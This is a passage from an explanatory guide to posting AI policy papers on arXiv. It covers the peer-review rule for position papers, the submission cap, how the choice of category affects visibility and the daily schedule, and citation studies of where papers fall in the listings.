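Requiring peer review first arguably defeats the purpose of a preprint server. Researchers post preprints because peer review takes months, and a position paper on a bill may be useless once the legislature has voted. The rule also treats a careful survey by specialists the same as one written by a chatbot. Authors can post elsewhere, and the Stanford Digital Repository offered to host such papers by Stanford authors and give them a DOI, a permanent identifier. But readers who follow arXiv's listings won't see them there. arXiv could reply that nobody would read those listings if they filled up with machine-written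 surveys, and given the numbers, it probably had no option without drawbacks.

Moderators can find it difficult to separate governance papers that study a policy from those that argue for one. A proposal to license AI developers fits the subject of cs.CY, but it is a position paper, so a journal or conference must accept it before it can go on arXiv. The same requirement applies in cs.LG and cs.AI because it covers all of computer science. It does not cover econ.GN, but moderators could move the paper from there to cs.CY if it contains no economics.

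A paper might compare what AI developers disclosed before and after a reporting law came into force, and recommend licensing based on the results. That is research on the effects of a policy, and the exemption should cover it even though the last section argues for something. The abstract should give the data and the finding before the recommendation. A paper that analyses the wording of several laws and concludes that they leave a gap is harder to judge. Legal scholars would consider it research, but a moderator trained in computer science might not. Its authors would be wise to have it accepted by a journal before submitting to arXiv, or at least to allow time for an appeal.

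### The cap on submissions

Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in at most two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the policy a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Before that, moderators limited unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. The cap applies to the person who submits, not to every author on the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysicist who blogs, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, the count runs across all categories and includes rejected papers, and a separate limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024. A position paper rejected for lack of proof of peer review can therefore use up half a month's allowance. Replacing an existing paper with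 a new version does not count as a new submission, but after the fifth version arXiv allows only one replacement a week. arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

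## How the category affects who sees the paper

Cross-lists put a paper in several daily listings, but it doesn't get an equally good place in each.

### The daily cycle

arXiv runs on US Eastern time. Submissions close at 14:00 on weekdays, and announcements go out at 20:00 from Sunday to Thursday. Subscribers get an e-mail for the subjects they follow that night or the next morning. *Availability of submissions*, arXiv's help page on timing, gives this schedule:

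| Submitted between (Eastern time) | Announced |
|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 and Tuesday 14:00 | Tuesday 20:00 |
| Tuesday 14:00 and Wednesday 14:00 | Wednesday 20:00 |
| Wednesday 14:00 and Thursday 14:00 | Thursday 20:00 |
| Thursday 14:00 and Friday 14:00 | Sunday 20:00 |
| Friday 14:00 and Monday 14:00 | Monday 20:00 |

A paper submitted at 13:55 on a Thursday is normally public six hours later, but one submitted at 14:05 is not public until Sunday evening. Monday's announcement covers three days of submissions, and the others cover one. Holidays can shift the schedule. At Thanksgiving in 2020, arXiv combined two days of submissions into one Sunday announcement, according to the *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*.

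The announcement also includes new versions of old papers, withdrawals, and cross-lists that authors have added to papers already public.

### How a listing is laid out

Each category has two pages for following new work. According to the archive page *Computer Science*, "new" shows the latest mailing with abstracts, and "recent" covers the last five mailings. The "recent" page omits abstracts, so many more papers fit on a screen.

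A category's "new" page has separate sections for new submissions, cross-lists and replacements. The new submissions section contains only papers with that category as their primary. The page is dated the morning after the announcement, so Friday's list contains papers that arXiv announced on Thursday evening.

The order within each part seems to follow the time of submission, as it did in the early 2000s. On the cs.AI page for Friday 20 February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the new papers are in ascending order of identifier. A paper's date stamp records when the author last pressed the submit button, according to *Submission Guidelines*, so an author who submits just after 14:00 and then reopens the submission to fix a typo probably loses the early place. If arXiv sorts strictly by date stamp, a paper released after a week on hold would appear first, because it would have the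 oldest stamp.

The "recent" page reverses the order. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the cs.AI page from April 2025, 15 of the category's own papers come first, starting with the newest. The cross-lists follow, each marked with the category it came from. A cross-list therefore can't reach the top of either page, whatever its submission time, unless the category has no new papers of its own that day.

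### How long it takes to read a list

The cs.AI page for 20 February 2026 has 260 entries, of which 67 are new papers with cs.AI as their primary category. The other 193 are cross-lists and replacements. A reader who spends ten seconds on each title needs about 11 minutes for the new papers and 43 for the whole page.

The other categories can be much quicker to read. The cs.CY list for November 2025 (*Computers and Society*, 2025) has 412 entries, or about 21 per announcement, and a reader could get through one announcement in three and a half minutes. The monthly count may be somewhat low, since the copy of the list could date from before the end of the month. The reading site papers.cool shows a similar volume, with 14 papers for 6 November 2026 (*Computers and Society*, 2026). stat.ML takes longer, at about 14 minutes for the 86 entries on 16 December 2025.

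Suppose a journal has accepted a researcher's paper on licensing AI developers. When submitting it to arXiv, the researcher could make cs.CY the primary category and cross-list to cs.AI, or do the reverse. Either way, the paper appears in both listings on the same evening.

With cs.AI as its primary category, the paper would be one of about 67 new papers on a day like 20 February. On average it would be listed 34th, and a reader starting from the top would reach it after five and a half minutes. As a cross-list, it would be listed 68th at best. If 120 of the other 193 entries were cross-lists, its average place among them would be about 127th, which the reader would reach after about 21 minutes. Many readers will have stopped by then, and some never look beyond the new submissions.

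In cs.CY the difference is small, because a reader reaches even the last of 21 entries in only three and a half minutes. So if visibility in the listings were all that mattered, the researcher would choose cs.AI as the primary. But cs.AI's definition doesn't include policy, and a moderator could reverse the choice. Also, the people most likely to use a licensing proposal probably read cs.CY, where the paper would be easy to find. The better reason to hesitate over cs.CY is that a minority of its papers wait a long time to be announced.

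### How fast the lists are growing

arXiv gives its cs.AI lists the same title whatever period they cover. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the list for that whole year, has 33,015 entries, or 90 per calendar day. The list for 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had reached 19,667 by 10 May, which is 151 per day. That is an increase of about two-thirds. The rate then held steady into the summer: *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the list for July, has 4,580 entries, or 148 per day. These totals include cross-lists, so they measure what a reader has to scan rather than how many authors chose cs.AI as their primary category.

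*Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists 531 entries in the five mailings up to 24 April 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 1,173 in the five up to 6 June 2025. This weekly comparison shows a larger increase than the yearly figures, but the yearly figures are a better guide because many authors post their papers around the submission deadline of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which falls shortly before early June.

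The cs.AI list is also about a quarter the size of arXiv's whole computer science archive. It had 3,761 entries in November 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and the archive had 15,237 the month before (*Computer Science*, 2025).

The number of papers with cs.AI as their primary category may be growing faster than the cs.AI list as a whole. Seven of them came before the first cross-list on 24 April 2024, 15 on the page from April 2025, and 67 on 20 February 2026. Three days are a very small sample, and daily numbers vary a lot. If the trend is real, cross-listing to cs.AI is less useful than it was. A reader starting from the top and spending ten seconds on each title would have reached the first cross-list after about a minute on the 2024 page and 11 minutes on the 2026 one.

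### Does a paper's place in the list matter?

The evidence comes from physics and is mostly about 20 years old. J. P. Dietrich, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, noticed that the daily astrophysics list, astro-ph, often began with papers submitted seconds after the deadline. For *The Importance of Being First* (2007), Dietrich reconstructed the lists from July 2002 to December 2005 and looked up each paper's citations. Papers listed first averaged 89.8 citations, compared with 44.6 for those in positions 10 to 40.

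Those averages are high because Dietrich used only papers ranked between about the top 1% and the top 13% for their position. This excluded a few famous papers, which can distort an average, and most of the rest, which get few citations.

The effect had three possible explanations. Readers might pay more attention to the top of the list, or authors might make a special effort to get their best papers there. The third possibility was that the deadline, then 16:00 Eastern, favoured Americans, who were at work at the time and whose papers might be cited more anyway. Dietrich ruled this out as the main cause, because the effect was even stronger among European authors, who had to submit late in the evening to get the top place.

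To separate the other two, Dietrich (2008) used submission times recovered from arXiv's server logs and compared three groups of papers by authors in the Americas:

- Papers in the first three places that went in within five minutes of the deadline had an average of 34.4 citations. Their authors were almost certainly aiming for the top.
- Papers in the same three places that went in more than an hour and a half after the deadline had 26.2. They got there by luck, for example on a slow day.
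- Papers in places 26 to 30 had 22.0.

Papers that landed at the top of the list by luck had 4.2 more citations than those far down it, an estimate of the effect of visibility. Papers placed at the top deliberately had another 8.2, presumably because authors knew which of their papers were good. Visibility therefore explained about a third of the total gap of 12.4 citations.

Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg (2009) pointed out that Dietrich's first study had ignored at least three-quarters of the papers in first place, and that the cut-offs might have helped produce the twofold difference. They repeated the work using medians, which let them keep the seldom-cited papers. They also added two high-energy physics lists, hep-th (theory) and hep-ph (phenomenology, which is closer to experiment), and counted downloads soon after announcement. The table shows how much higher the median was for papers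 in first place than for papers lower down, for citations (2002–2004) and downloads (2002 to early 2007). "Accidental" means papers whose authors had not submitted just after the deadline.

| List | Papers per day | Citations, all | Citations, accidental | Downloads, all | Downloads, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| astro-ph | 29.8 | +83% | +44% | +82% | +53% |
| hep-th | 12.8 | +50% | +38% | +61% | +44% |
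| hep-ph | 15.9 | +100% | +71% | +58% | +46% |

Surprisingly, papers that spend one day at the top of a list still have more citations years later. Haque and Ginsparg suggest that the extra readers produce a few early citations, which lead more people to read and cite the paper. The download figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. The papers that reached the top by accident are also not quite a random sample, since some got there because few people had submitted that day.

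In astro-ph, the median number of citations fell over the first few places in the listing and hardly changed after the seventh. That weakens the case for choosing a primary category to get a better place. A paper that is 34th in cs.AI and one that is 127th are both well past the point where place made a difference in astrophysics. A cross-listed paper does lose its chance of being among the first few, but very few papers with cs.AI as their primary category get one of those places either.

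In *Last but not Least*, Haque and Ginsparg (2010) found that the last papers in the two high-energy physics lists were cited almost as much as the first. In hep-ph, the median was 12 citations for papers in last place and for those in first place by accident, but only 6 for those in the middle. In hep-th, papers submitted in the last 20 minutes before the deadline that ended up last had a median of 19.5 citations, although part of that may be due to the authors rather than the position.

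One possible reason is that some people read the list backwards, on the "recent" page. They were a minority in high-energy physics, but in computer science in 2002–2004, about 85% of those who followed the daily lists on the website used that page. If that is still true, the best time to submit an AI paper may be just before 14:00 rather than just after. Most readers would also see only titles and authors at first, so an informative title would matter more than on a page with abstracts.

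In the closest recent study, also on astronomy, Sharma and Desai (2026) compared the citations of 37,173 papers published in six journals from 2020 to 2023. In five of the journals, the median citation count was 12% to 26% lower for papers submitted at weekends, which all go into Monday's longer list, than for weekday papers. In *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, the median was 13 for weekend papers and 16 for weekday papers. The sixth journal showed a similar gap, but its sample was too small to be conclusive. Weekend papers may get less attention in the longer list, or different kinds of authors may submit at weekends. Sharma and Desai couldn't tell which, and they warn against using their results as advice on when to submit. In 2009, Haque and Ginsparg found that the day of announcement made no difference to median citations.

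No comparable study of the AI categories seems to exist, and the physics results could overstate or understate how much a paper's position in the list matters there. The cs.AI page had 260 entries in February 2026, almost nine times as many as an average astro-ph list had in 2002–2004. A longer list gives readers more reason to stop early, but also more reason to stop using the list and rely on searches, colleagues or social media, and then position would hardly matter.

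Dietrich thought the real problem was that astronomers were missing papers they needed. Shuffling the list for each reader would only change which papers they missed. Dietrich discussed dividing astro-ph into smaller subjects as one remedy, and arXiv split it into six in January 2009. AI papers have had separate categories for much longer, but generous cross-listing lengthens the list in each category again.

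### Feeds, tools and studies that rely on categories

A paper's category often determines whether it reaches the many people and programs that get arXiv papers without opening a listing page. arXiv publishes an RSS feed for each category, which a reader's software can check for new papers, and an API that lets programs search the collection. For instance, the query "cat:cs.CY" finds papers with cs.CY as their primary category or as a cross-list. Each paper's record gives its primary category separately, so a program can then keep only the papers whose primary category is cs.CY.

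Demand for arXiv's API is heavy. In *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*, Maltzan (2026) told users in May that arXiv was postponing any increase in its request limit while it worked on server errors. The limit gives developers a reason to build tools that follow a few categories rather than all of them.

ARIA's *Autonomous Research Intelligence* describes an automated service that collects each day's new papers in cs.AI, cs.LG, robotics and quantitative biology and has Anthropic's Claude models score them for novelty from 0 to 10. A paper listed only in cs.CY gets no score. Cross-listing it to cs.AI might get it scored, depending on how the service treats cross-lists. papers.cool does have a page for cs.CY, but readers have to know to open it.

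Studies of research output have the same problem, and it can be large. Sharma and Desai kept only papers whose primary category was in astrophysics. For one of the journals they studied, the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics*, this removed 1,381 of 2,983 papers. Most of the removed papers had a primary category in high-energy physics or gravitation. The restriction made sense for a study of astro-ph listings, but a count of cosmology papers that used it would have missed nearly half the journal.

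A count of AI papers can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of AI research is about governance, and defines AI research as papers whose primary category is cs.AI, cs.LG, cs.CL or stat.ML. This leaves out the licensing paper, whose primary category is cs.CY, even if it is cross-listed to cs.AI. Counting cross-lists would include that paper but still miss those listed only in cs.CY, so governance would look rarer than it is. Adding all of cs.CY would overcorrect, because the category also takes papers on subjects such as computers in education, which may have nothing to do with AI. The analyst would do better to search the titles and abstracts in cs.CY for AI terms and check a sample by hand.
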